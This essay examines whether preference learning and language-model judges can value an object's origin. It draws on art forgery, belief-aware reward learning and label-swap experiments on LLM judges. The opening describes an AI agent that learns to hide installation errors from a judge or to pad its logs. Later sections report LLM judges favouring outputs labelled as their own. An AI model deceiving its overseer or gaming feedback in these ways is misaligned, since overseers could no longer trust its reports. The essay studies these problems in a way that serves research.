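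Their own examples involve an AI agent that installs software while the judge reads a log. In one, the agent can hide the error messages from a failed installation. If the judge is not suspicious enough when the log shows no messages, training favours hiding the errors. In the other, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent chooses a long, detailed log, which the judge dislikes reading. If she suspects that a missing message means the agent skipped the job, training may favour the long log.

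The trusting judge need not have made a mistake when she gave her feedback. Perhaps 95% of certified canvases were authentic at the time. The problem arises when training changes the system's behaviour but the learned scores still reflect the old rate of forgery. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the judge knew the system's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences. She would then assign a value of 2 to certified canvases from a system that always forges.

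### Different values, the same choices

An obvious repair is to include the judge's beliefs in the training calculation. Lang and colleagues find that, assuming unlimited data and exact knowledge of her beliefs, her choices would then determine G up to a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of changes to G that some reward function could produce and that leave every expected value in B·G the same.

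Suppose that every painting in the data has a certificate, and that judges also compare the paintings with an empty frame worth 0. The data then show that a certified canvas is worth 9.6, but nothing more. If an original is worth g and a copy c, the only constraint is

0.95g + 0.05c = 9.6

The true pair (10, 2) satisfies this equation, but so does (9.6, 9.6), which ignores history and is what standard training learns. So does (9, 21), which values copies above originals. Adding 1 to the value of an original and subtracting 19 from the value of a copy never changes the judge's choices. No algorithm can tell from the data alone which pair is correct, and a system that learned (9, 21) would prefer forgeries even if originals were cheaper.

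Now add some canvases without certificates, which judges believe are authentic with a probability of 10%. Their expected value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which gives another equation:

0.10g + 0.90c = 2.8

Subtracting this from the equation above gives 0.85(g − c) = 6.8, so g − c = 8, the true gap. We can recover it even though the judges never learned for certain whether any canvas was authentic, because the certificate changed their beliefs by a known amount.

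The calculation depends on knowing the judge's beliefs. A learner that treated the certificate as proof of authenticity, and its absence as proof of a copy, would estimate a gap of only 6.8. A judge whose belief changed by half as much, but who cared twice as much about authenticity, would also make the same choices, since 0.425 × 16 is also 6.8. Lang and colleagues cite Mindermann and Armstrong for the point that, without further assumptions, choices don't reveal both what a person values and how she turns her values into choices.

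Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. If judges give the uncertified canvases a 20% chance of being authentic and the learner assumes 10%, it infers a gap of about 7.1 instead of 8. But the guarantee weakens when the evidence barely changes the judges' beliefs, so weak evidence about provenance is a poor basis for measuring how much people care about it. If judges are 95% sure of certified canvases and 90% sure of the others, and the learner assumes 95% and 92%, it infers a gap of 13.3.

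Lang and colleagues tested the repair on four versions of their software examples, using a simulated judge with known beliefs. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for beliefs found it three times. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the choices had left the values ambiguous. The environments were tiny and the judge was perfectly predictable, so the results confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about real annotators.

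The assumption that judges care about expected value may also fit art poorly. A collector might find that a 5% chance of forgery spoils the whole experience, and value the canvas at 6 instead of 9.6. A learner using the equations above would then produce a wrong estimate of how much she values originals or copies, even if it were given her exact beliefs.

### Modelling beliefs about features

Writing down a judge's beliefs about everything that might have happened is also impractical, because nobody assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of owners and restorers. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people instead think in terms of a limited number of features, such as whether a painting is authentic. Each feature is weighted by how much the judge likes it. The true value of an outcome is the sum of the features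 it really has, each multiplied by its weight. The judge's rating is the same sum, calculated with the features she believes it has.

This framework suits history-dependent values because a feature can describe a whole sequence of events. Lang and Forré don't require the value to be a sum of rewards for separate steps, so they allow preferences that violate the reward hypothesis.

In one of their examples, a child named Alice rates four stories that vary in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 show that her weights for these features are −2, 2, 1 and −1, respectively. Three ratings are enough if the learner is built on the assumption that a child who likes scary stories dislikes moral lessons to the same degree. Prior knowledge can replace data in this way, provided it is correct.

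The method works when the judge's beliefs about the items she sees, treated as lists of numbers, can be scaled and added to produce the true features of every possible outcome. Lang and Forré call such a model complete. In the painting example, let the features be "is a painting", with a weight of 2, and "is authentic", with a weight of 8. Judges believe that a certified canvas has the features (1, 0.95) and an uncertified one (1, 0.10). A certified forgery actually has the features (1, 0), which equal about 1.118 times the uncertified list minus 0.118 times the certified one. Applying the same multipliers to the uncertified rating of 2.8 and the certified rating of 9.6 gives 2, the correct value of the forgery, although no judge knowingly rated one.

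If judges never believe that a feature is present, a learner cannot infer its weight from their ratings. Lang and Forré imagine a judge who rates several pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Her ratings are consistent with any weight on security flaws, so the learner might conclude that she likes them. Adding one piece of code with a flaw she notices solves the problem, even though she still misses the first flaw. The equivalent for art would be a dataset in which nobody suspects a forgery. A few suspected forgeries would help, provided the learner knows which ones the judges suspected.

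Since nobody has a full list of the features people use, Lang and Forré also ask when a substitute model is good enough. In their terms, a substitute covers the true model if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the true model can. If the substitute is also complete, the learner can recover the right values without knowing which features the judge uses. But a more flexible substitute leaves at least as much ambiguity, and often more.

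They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The judge looks from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the learner allows a different reward for every arrangement, her feedback leaves the values ambiguous. If it assumes that rotating or reflecting the grid makes no difference to her, the ambiguity disappears. A learner could similarly assume that nobody cares which day of the week the master painted on, and it would then need much less data.

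For practical use, Lang and Forré propose building the substitute from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Researchers have found features inside language models that people can interpret, so such a model might represent both what happened and what a person would believe about it. The idea seems promising for provenance, since language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people authenticate art, but Lang and Forré report no experiments.

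### The pointers problem

The equations so far assume that "authentic" means the same thing to the judge and the learner. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that matching the two meanings is a major difficulty in its own right, which he calls the pointers problem. People care about things they infer, such as other people's happiness, and not about the sights and sounds they infer them from. They also care about the things themselves and not just their own estimates of them. Someone who pays to have her name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system wants the name to be there, even if she never finds out whether it is.

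Statisticians call an inferred quantity of this kind a latent variable. Wentworth asks what, if anything, a latent variable in a person's model of the world corresponds to in the world itself, or in an AI system's different model of it. Without an answer, it isn't clear what a system that learns that person's values is supposed to learn.

Authenticity is one of the easier cases, because there is usually a fact about who painted a canvas. But suppose we know from records that an assistant painted the sleeves and the master only retouched the face. A collector who wants "a painting by the master" may never have considered such a case, so her notion of authenticity doesn't settle whether the canvas qualifies. One proposal is that the system should use whatever account of authorship she would trust more than her own, as she might already trust an expert on workshop practice.

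Contagion is harder to model. If someone values Kennedy's sweater because she believes that something of him remains in it, the latent variable may have nothing to refer to. The system could instead use the fact that Kennedy wore the sweater. Whether this is right depends on what she would want if she stopped believing that something of him remains in it, and her present choices may not reveal that.

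Some critics see little harm in values that refer to nothing, which seems right when the value rests on an isolated belief. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, a system that shares her values only wastes some effort. The view seems less plausible when the belief supports much of what a person cares about. A family might base many of its decisions on an heirloom's supposed connection to an ancestor. If the connection turned out to be imaginary, the family would need to rethink those decisions as well as the heirloom.

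Others reply that current language models already understand what people mean by phrases like "a genuine Vermeer". They plainly do in most conversations, but that doesn't ensure that their training rewards the right thing. If every item has a certificate, judges' choices are equally consistent with a preference for certificates and a preference for originals, however well the system understands the difference.

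A more radical objection is that people care only about their own beliefs, including future ones. On this view, a collector wants a real Vermeer because fakes tend to be exposed, as van Meegeren's were, and she would hate to find out later that hers was fake. One test is to offer her money to have A secretly replaced with B tonight, on condition that she forgets the deal and nobody ever discovers the swap. If she cared only about what she will believe, she should accept even a small payment. Many collectors would presumably refuse, though what people say about such an odd offer is weak evidence of what they would do.

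There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that choices can settle the matter. Averaging any preference about a hidden fact over the person's beliefs about that fact gives a preference about observations alone that leads to the same choices. A judge who values authenticity at 8 makes the same choices as one who values certified canvases at 9.6 and uncertified ones at 2.8 for their own sake. The first description is still the better explanation if it keeps predicting correctly when the evidence changes. For example, it predicts that a certificate from a disgraced expert will lose most of its value, while the second would need another number for that case.

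### If values can depend on any history

Adding another number works for any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with discussing this point. Whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other. One such function gives 1 point whenever the agent does what it would do after a given history, and 0 otherwise. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a function of this kind.

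Shah argued that theorems about rational choice don't by themselves show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, because the theorems exclude no behaviour if utilities can depend on whole histories. This is also a problem for learning values, because a preference model that can assign any value to any history can fit any set of choices and predicts nothing about the next one.

The problem is worse for art, because every original has a unique past. Suppose a record contains 20 yes-or-no facts about each object, such as whether the master touched it and whether it survived a fire. These facts allow 1,048,576 different pasts, and a model that gives each past its own value would need data on every one. If each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the model has only 20 weights to learn. Allowing every pair of facts to interact brings the total to 210, which is still manageable. Some interactions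 are clearly needed, since a maker's touch matters more for sculpture than for furniture.

A domain that includes every detail also makes it impossible to tell mistakes from preferences. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Normally this is evidence of confusion or carelessness. But if the learner may treat "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different options, her choices are consistent. The learner could also explain a judge's failure to spot a forgery as a preference for forgeries at that particular time.

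*a simple toy coherence theorem* avoids the difficulty by counting only the value of the final state and setting all earlier rewards to zero. It notes that if the learner could choose the earlier rewards freely, "any policy is optimal for some nontrivial values/rewards". This restriction keeps the theorem from being trivial, but it also rules out history-dependent value unless the final state includes a record of the past. A complete record would bring the problem back because no two routes would end in the same state. A record of the maker alone is a reasonable compromise. Two canvases that the master painted in different months would then count as the same kind of thing, and a learner could use choices about one to predict choices about the other.

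Shah's observation also doesn't make every explanation equally likely. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues, against Shah, that pressure towards coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more probable even if it logically excludes none. A utility function that rewards twitching is possible but implausible. The same is true of a collector who cares only about paintings finished on a Tuesday. The experiments on originals and duplicates suggest which facts a learner should consider first, such as who made the object, whether it is a copy and who owned it. These assumptions are drawn from other evidence, so if the learner has excluded a fact that people care about, more choices of the same kind may never correct the mistake.

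### Which comparisons are informative

The most useful comparisons keep the object the same and change only its stated past. If judges see two identical canvases, one described as the original and the other as a copy, beauty, size and condition can't explain a preference between them. Ordinary sales or ratings are much less informative, because originals also tend to be older, more famous and better cared for than copies.

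Researchers should also ask the judges how likely they think each description is to be true. Otherwise, a small gap could mean either that judges don't care about the past or that they don't believe the description. Disbelief is a practical concern, since what Liao and colleagues told visitors about Perry's tapestries barely changed the visitors' beliefs.

If researchers vary only the certificate, they still cannot tell how much judges value authenticity, because judges may also like the certificate itself. A gap of 6.8 between certified and uncertified canvases fits a value of 8 for authenticity, but it also fits a value of 6.8 for the certificate and nothing for authenticity. Researchers can instead leave the certificate in place and change how far judges trust it, for example by telling some of them that the expert who signed it has often been wrong. Any liking for the certificate itself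 then cancels out. If judges' confidence falls from 95% to 45% and the value they give the canvas drops from 9.6 to 5.6, dividing the drop of 4 by the 0.5 drop in confidence again gives 8 for authenticity.

Unanimous choices don't show how strong a preference is, so researchers can also ask judges to choose between a damaged original and a copy in perfect condition. By increasing the damage until half the judges switch to the copy, researchers can estimate roughly how much damage the typical judge would accept for the sake of the original's history.

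Facts about the past also need to vary separately. If the master painted and owned every original in the data, and had nothing to do with the copies, no number of choices will show whether judges care that he painted a canvas or that he owned it. Including a canvas he owned but didn't paint, and one he painted but immediately sold, would separate the two. A speculator would make the same choices as an art lover in most of these comparisons, so some comparisons should offer a canvas that the judge must keep and can never sell or show to anyone.

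## Do language models take an object's origin into account?

A description of an object can tell a language model who made it, so identical objects with different origins need not produce identical inputs. But the model's judgments may still not change when the stated origin changes, or may not change as people's do. This matters for preference learning because engineers usually build preference models from language models. They also increasingly use language models as "LLM judges", which rate or compare outputs in place of a person.

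To test language models, some researchers describe an object's past and ask the model what the object is. Others show a model the same text with different origin labels, which are true or false statements about who or what made the text.

### Naming an object by its past

In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, Musker and Pavlick (2024) tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and the open model Falcon-40B on stories that psychologists had written for a 2004 experiment on people. In one story, Jane wants to wipe up spilled water, so she attaches a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick. John later finds the object and presses it against another spill. Each story gives the object's history (why Jane made it), its structure, John's goal and his action. Other versions change exactly one of these so that it no longer fits a mop, for example by replacing the cloth with plastic bags. The person or model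 then rates from 1 to 7 how appropriate it is to call the object a mop.

According to HIPE, the theory behind the stories, an object's history is mainly a cause of its structure. Someone who knows the structure should therefore learn little more from the history, as with the engineer who has a complete inspection of a bridge.

Spoiling the structure lowered people's naming ratings by 2.7 points and GPT-4's by 2.5. Spoiling the history while keeping the structure the same lowered them by only 0.7 and 0.8. GPT-4 therefore gave an object's history a small weight of its own when naming it, much as people did. When Musker and Pavlick allowed only a yes or a no, history no longer affected GPT-4's naming, presumably because "mop" was still a good enough name.

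The other two models did worse. GPT-3's naming ratings fell by 5.2 points for a spoiled history and 2.7 for a spoiled structure, whereas people's ratings fell more for a spoiled structure. Musker and Pavlick doubt, however, that GPT-3 could use a seven-point scale properly. In a second experiment, on whether the object would do its job, a spoiled history made no reliable difference to Falcon-40B's ratings. The evidence for GPT-4 is also limited, because the stories covered only a mop, a pencil and a whistle, and the 2004 paper may have been in GPT-4's training data. In these experiments, "history" means the purpose for which someone made an object, which matters less to an art collector than who made it.

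In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM stories in which scientists turn one thing into another, such as a chicken into a worm. The result might still look like a chicken but break down organic matter instead of producing eggs. GPT-3 was about 80 percentage points more likely to call it a worm if its purpose had changed, but only 11 points more likely if its appearance had. Changing what it was made of had a larger effect than changing its appearance, but a smaller one than changing its purpose. The pattern was much weaker in BLOOM's answers.

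Psychologists use such transformations to test for essentialism. But an object's purpose and material are both part of its present state. Every transformed chicken started out as a chicken, so the experiments never varied the animal's origin.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing origin when they reran older studies about animals born to one species and raised by another. People typically classify such an animal by its birth species. A smaller version of GPT-3 gave the majority human answer 19% of the time in one set of studies and 7% in another. It gave the majority answer about 70% of the time in studies that also mentioned what the animal was for, which suggests that purpose rather than birth guided its answers.

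Such tests are also hard to interpret because a model can discount an object's appearance without considering its origin. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) reproduces models' answers to two classic cases, a raccoon that doctors alter to look and smell like a skunk, and a coffeepot that someone converts into a bird feeder. One answer was that the animal was still a raccoon because its genetic makeup had not changed. Most adults would agree, but genes are a present feature, and a perfect duplicate of the raccoon would have them too.

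There seems to be no published test of this kind on a model newer than GPT-4. Given how much changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, these failures are probably weak evidence about current models.

### The same passages with the labels swapped

Experiments with origin labels are more recent, and some include people for comparison. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells a trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which passage in each pair better matched the named style, such as Cockney or science fiction.

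Haverals and Martin presented the pairs in three ways:

- Blind: the passages were simply "A" and "B".

- True labels: Queneau's passage had a label saying that a human wrote it, and GPT-4's had one saying that it was AI-generated.

- Reversed labels: the same two labels, swapped.

Each person saw only one of these conditions, so those in the blind condition had no reason to think about AI. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

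| Judges | Blind | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The passages were the same in every condition, so the last column measures the effect of the labels alone. People and models both favoured whichever passage had the human label, but the models did so far more strongly. Each of the 13 models showed a larger effect than the average for people. Llama 4 Maverick showed the smallest effect of the models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the largest.

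The Bradley–Terry formula can convert the shares in the table into a weight on the label. If a human label adds w to a passage's score, moving that label from Queneau's passage to GPT-4's changes the difference between their scores by 2w. This gives a w of about 0.28 for people and 0.72 for the models. If two passages were equally good, people would choose the one labelled human about 57% of the time, and the models about 67%.

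The original labels may have biased the comparison against GPT-4, because one named a celebrated author and the other used the unflattering word "generated". Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment on the models with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and again with "AI-authored" against "Human-authored". Both times, the effect was about as large as with the original labels. It also persisted at a temperature of 0, which removes random variation from a model's answers. These checks didn't include people, so some of the 13.7-point human effect could still come from respect for Queneau.

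The effect also appears with writing by models other than GPT-4. In a second study, 14 models each wrote versions of all 30 exercises, and the same 14 models judged them against Queneau's. Swapping the labels shifted choices by 25.8 points on average. The shift ranged from −6.7 to 70.0 points across individual pairings of judge and writer, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

### When the label conflicts with the text

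One of Queneau's exercises forbids the letter "e", so anyone can check which passage obeys the rule. Wright's translation does, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 28.9% of runs when it was labelled as AI-written and in 63.9% when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it less often under the human label (18.2%) than under the AI label (38.7%). Only 31 and 33 people judged this exercise in the two conditions, so this drop may be due to chance, but they showed no sign of favouring a supposedly human author as the models did.

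The models also explained each choice, and their reasons often changed with the labels. In the Cockney exercise, Wright spells words as a Cockney speaker would pronounce them, while GPT-4 mostly adds slang to standard English. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised Wright's version for its commitment to the accent when the labels were true, but Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible" when they were reversed.

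Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations from the second study, in which the same model discussed the same two passages with true and with reversed labels. Swapping the labels reversed the model's choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When a model discussed rule-following both times, its argument switched sides in 30.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% for arguments about clarity. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they don't show what caused the choices.

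The experiment can't show whether the models or the people valued human authorship for its own sake. The question was which passage better fits a style, and the answer depends on the words on the page. The models may have treated the label as evidence about those words, or they may have learned to associate the word "AI" with criticism from their training text. In either case, the label changed a judgment about the passage's present features.

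Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human preferences amplifies the bias, because it rewards models for deferring to human judgment. This is plausible but untested. A direct test would compare the same model before and after such training, using the same passages and labels.

### A name in a filename

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found much less consistent effects with a subtler label. Popov, an economist, took four documents he had written without AI help and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, all recent models, to mark the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. He varied only the filename, which either gave no author or labelled the document as coming from Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model marked every combination of document and filename 152 times.

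Popov compared files named after an AI model with files that had no name or Sergey's name. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol scored the AI-named files 0.09 points lower and Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 lower, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 higher. The differences between individual documents were larger. Sonnet scored AI-named files 0.15 points lower for a teaching assignment but 0.23 higher for an extract from a popular book. When a file had Sonnet's own name rather than a rival's, Sonnet scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher and the book extract 0.56 points lower.

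How the model received the filename also seemed to matter. When the filename was in the prompt, Sonnet gave the exam answer an average mark of 3.56 with no author and 4.25 with Claude's name. In a small exploratory check with uploaded files, the averages were 4.77 and 4.49, so Claude's name lowered the mark. The check used a different set-up with different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

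Popov then had the three models write 90 texts and mark all of them under eight filenames. All three gave higher marks to files with human names than to files with AI names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. Sonnet's apparent preference for AI names had reversed, though this may be partly because the comparison left out the files with no name. About 18% of the variation due to labels was consistent from one text to another for Sonnet, compared with about 63% for the other two models.

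The 0.09-point disadvantage in marks can't be compared directly with the 34-point shift in choices because the two are on different scales. Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's marks fell within about 0.3 points of its average for the same document and filename, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.15. If two texts were otherwise equal and their marks varied independently, the disadvantage would put the AI-named file behind in roughly two-thirds of comparisons, ignoring ties. A Bradley–Terry model trained on those comparisons would learn a weight of about 0.7. If one text were a full point better, the same disadvantage would almost never change the result.

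The average size of Popov's effects is therefore compatible with Haverals and Martin's results, but the changes of sign are harder to reconcile. Popov used newer models, gave them one document at a time and put the author in a filename, whereas Haverals and Martin placed two explicit labels side by side. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Contrasting labels probably enlarge the effect in people too, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged about their paired paintings.

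### "Your own" and "another model's"

An origin label can also name the judging model as the maker. Many researchers have reported that language models favour themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found "massive self-preferences" across five studies and about 20,000 queries. *AI AI Bias* (2024) found that models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to choose products and academic papers described by a language model over ones described by a person. The descriptions themselves differed, so a preference for a certain prose style could explain the result even if the models ignored origin.

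In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections of story ingredients instead of prose. They gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence ingredients, such as an event or a character, and each model picked 20 of them, 30 times over. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. When the selections had no labels saying where they came from, most judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. But this preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

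To test the effect of labels, they paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had rated about equally in the blind test. They then told the judge that each selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the true source made no detectable difference.

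This design varies the stated origin and the true origin separately, which most label experiments don't do. The judges' ratings followed the stated origin, even when it was false. The selections themselves gave the judges usable evidence of the true origin, because each model had recognisable habits. A simple classifier identified the source of a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

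The effect varied with the model and with the quality being rated, so a single bonus for a favoured origin would describe these judges badly. For six of the ten models, the "own" label raised ratings above the blind level and the "other" label lowered them. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5 only the decrease. The effect was larger for originality (0.53 points) than for coherence (0.29 points). When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

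In a much broader survey, *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a proposed answer from 1 to 7. On average across 40 model versions, the same answer scored 0.105 points higher when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another model. That is about a quarter of the effect Chae and colleagues found on a scale of the same length. Labels may matter less here because a factual answer can be right or wrong, unlike a choice of story ingredients.

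Satla and Nagaraj also tested whether the label changed what models did. They gave models wrong answers and let them choose different ones. In the matched comparison, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer, whichever label it had. That test was too easy to reveal a small effect, but on a separate set of public questions the "own" label again had no consistent effect on final answers, although it still raised ratings. Strong evidence about an answer may override the label when the model has to decide. Paintings A and B provide no such evidence, because all their present features are the same.

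### An original against its exact copy

These experiments show that language models can respond to stated origin, though the strength and sometimes the direction of the response differ from people's. But the models judged only which text was better written, more original or more reliable. In published work, no one appears to have directly asked a language model what an original is worth compared with an exact copy.

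Researchers could test a language model with the hypothetical scenarios used in the experiments in *Art and authenticity*, almost unchanged. A model that only associated the word "original" with praise might not reproduce people's answers to the covered-bridge scenario, where they rated a copy lower but not a coincidental match. New objects and stories would make a better test than the published ones, since a current model was probably trained on text about the experiments and could repeat their results.

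Researchers would also need to separate a model's predictions about people from its own ratings. A model might correctly predict that collectors will pay far more for painting A than for painting B, yet give both the same score when rating them itself. A model's ratings can also depend more on origin than people's do, as happened with Haverals and Martin's models. Asking a model to predict people's choices and, in a separate conversation, to rate the objects itself would reveal either mismatch.

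The test should ask about beauty as well as overall worth. If the description states that A and B look exactly alike, a judge that follows Kulka's division between aesthetic and artistic value should rate them equally beautiful but may still value A more. A judge that calls B's colours duller is using origin to answer a question about appearance, much as the models did with Queneau's style. The test would not settle whether that should count as an error.

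Nearly all of this evidence comes from general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges, so trained reward models need their own tests. A reward model may inherit some response to origin labels from the language model it starts as, and its later training on comparisons could strengthen or weaken that response. If those comparisons never mention who made anything, they don't determine how much weight an origin label should get, and the weight it does get may depend on incidental features of the earlier training.

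A researcher could easily measure that weight by scoring two catalogue entries that are identical except that one says the master painted the canvas and the other says a copyist painted it as an exact duplicate. The difference between the scores is the weight the model gives to the stated origin, plus any effect of the wording, which averaging over several paraphrases would help to reduce. A positive difference for one painting would be weak evidence that the model had learned people's values. If it had, the difference should be larger for a hand-worked sculpture than for a chair, and close to zero for two correct copies of the same poem. The model may even need to score the copy higher when the copy has the more remarkable past, as with Rembrandt's copy of Lastman.

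## Can a model be given a history it can trust?

A catalogue entry that attributes a painting to a master helps a preference model only if the attribution is true. To learn an object's past, a model must either infer it from traces in the object or rely on someone's statement, and forgers have long faked both kinds of evidence.

### What paint and canvas reveal

Chemists can sometimes date a painting from its white lead. This pigment contains radioactive lead-210 and usually a little radium-226, which slowly decays into more lead-210. Smelting removes most of the radium from the ore, so in fresh paint the lead-210 is far more active than the radium. That excess halves about every 22 years, and after 300 years less than a ten-thousandth is left.

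In the 1960s, the chemist Bernard Keisch tested white lead from van Meegeren's *Emmaus*. Each gram gave about 8.5 decays per minute from lead-210 and 0.8 from radium, an excess of 7.7. If the paint had been 300 years old, it would have started at about 98,000 decays per minute, which is implausibly high. Paint made in 1937 would have started at only about 20.

Other pigments expose a forgery because they are too recent. Wolfgang Beltracchi's fake Heinrich Campendonk, supposedly from 1914, sold for almost €2.9 million in 2006. Chemists then found that it contained titanium white, which painters could not buy in 1914. Beltracchi said he had used a tube of zinc white whose label didn't mention the titanium.

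Canvas is useful too, because software can count the threads in an X-ray image and match pieces cut from the same roll. But van Meegeren painted on old canvas, so a test of the canvas alone would have supported his story. He also knew that alcohol softens recent oil paint, so he mixed a synthetic resin into his paint and baked it hard. *Emmaus* passed the alcohol test, and chemists identified the resin only after his arrest. A painting that passes a test may therefore still be the work of a forger who prepared for it.

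### Attribution by machine

Machine-learning authentication mostly automates the study of style. Developers train a network on photographs of works that experts accept as an artist's and of works by other people. The network then estimates the probability that the artist painted a picture it hasn't seen before. In 2023, Hassan Ugail of the University of Bradford and colleagues reported 98% accuracy for a program that recognises Raphael's work. It attributed most of the *Madonna della Rosa* to Raphael but not the face of Joseph, which some art historians had already doubted was his.

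The disputes concern pictures whose authorship is uncertain. Also in 2023, Ugail and Christopher Brooke used facial recognition to compare the Madonna in the de Brécy Tondo with the one in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. They found a 97% similarity and concluded that the same artist had painted both. Later that year, the Swiss company Art Recognition ran its own program on the Tondo and reported an 85% probability that Raphael had not painted it. The two measurements are compatible, since a good copy would also produce a close match between faces. For the same reason, the similarity is weak support for the conclusion that one artist painted both.

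Art Recognition had earlier reported a 91% probability that Rubens did not paint *Samson and Delilah*, which London's National Gallery holds and attributes to him. Such a figure is hard to interpret because developers can check a program's accuracy on pictures whose authorship is settled, but disputed pictures may differ from these in condition, restoration or the involvement of assistants.

The training labels also come from experts, so a network can learn their mistakes. Goodman's point about the experts of the 1930s would also apply to a network trained in 1938, when the accepted Vermeers included *Emmaus*.

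### Who wrote this text?

A text file has no pigment or canvas to examine, so a detector that receives only the text must rely on the words. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI reported that its own caught only 26% of AI-written texts in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, and withdrew it in 2023.

Detection of AI-written text had improved greatly by 2025. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people who often used language models for writing to judge 300 articles, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors on passages of medium length or longer. Detectors of this kind look for habits of phrasing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives overuse of "quietly" as an example. But these habits are specific to particular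 models, and developers or writers can remove them.

Reward models can learn to use such clues even if nobody intends them to. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model separately on each of 25 random samples of a preference dataset. Each comparison appeared in 20 of the samples. They measured how far a comparison had been memorised by taking the average probability that the 20 models trained on it gave to the user's actual choice, and subtracting the average for the other 5 models.

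One of their datasets, PRISM, contains answers from 21 language models. The reward models never received the names of these language models, but the two best predictors of what they memorised were which language model had written each answer and how strongly the user had preferred the winning answer. On comparisons outside their training data, the reward models did much worse when an answer from a generally preferred model had lost. They had apparently learned to recognise the style of the models people usually like, and then had to memorise the exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these are associations and don't establish what caused the scores.

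The users presumably chose most answers for their content, and the reward model used authorship as a shortcut for quality, though this can look like learning to value origin. The reward model would overrate bad answers from a popular model and from any model that imitated the popular model's style. *DynaCF* (2026) notes that such shortcuts can become stronger when developers use a reward model's scores to train other models.

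### Why a proxy fails as copies improve

A proxy for origin is a present feature that tends to accompany a certain past. Suppose half the canvases on the market are originals, and a test of style passes 95% of originals but only 5% of copies. A canvas that passes is then an original with a probability of

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95

If forgers improve until half of all copies pass, the probability that a passing object is original falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 0.66. Perfect duplicates pass as often as originals, so the probability is 0.5, the same as a buyer would assume without the test.

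As with the certificates, a reward model trained in the first of these markets would keep scoring canvases by the old odds. A system trained on its scores would probably learn to make copies that pass, so the proxy fails fastest when someone optimises against it.

Forgers can't prepare for tests that haven't been invented. Van Meegeren prepared for the alcohol test, but he could not have prepared for the measurement of lead-210 that chemists developed decades later. Doubtful objects, and samples from them, are therefore worth keeping for future methods. But later tests can't distinguish a perfect duplicate from the original, so someone has to have kept track of which canvas was which.

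### Which sources do models believe?

A statement about origin can distinguish two objects that no test can tell apart, but a false statement can be worded exactly like a true one. A model therefore has to judge how reliable the source is. Three studies from 2026 kept a claim fixed and changed only its stated source, to measure how much the source affects a model's answers or actions. The experiments on origin labels, by contrast, mostly measured ratings of quality.

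In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight language models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Every model favoured a claim with a source over one marked as having none. Eleven favoured claims from government agencies and newspapers over claims from private individuals and social media users.

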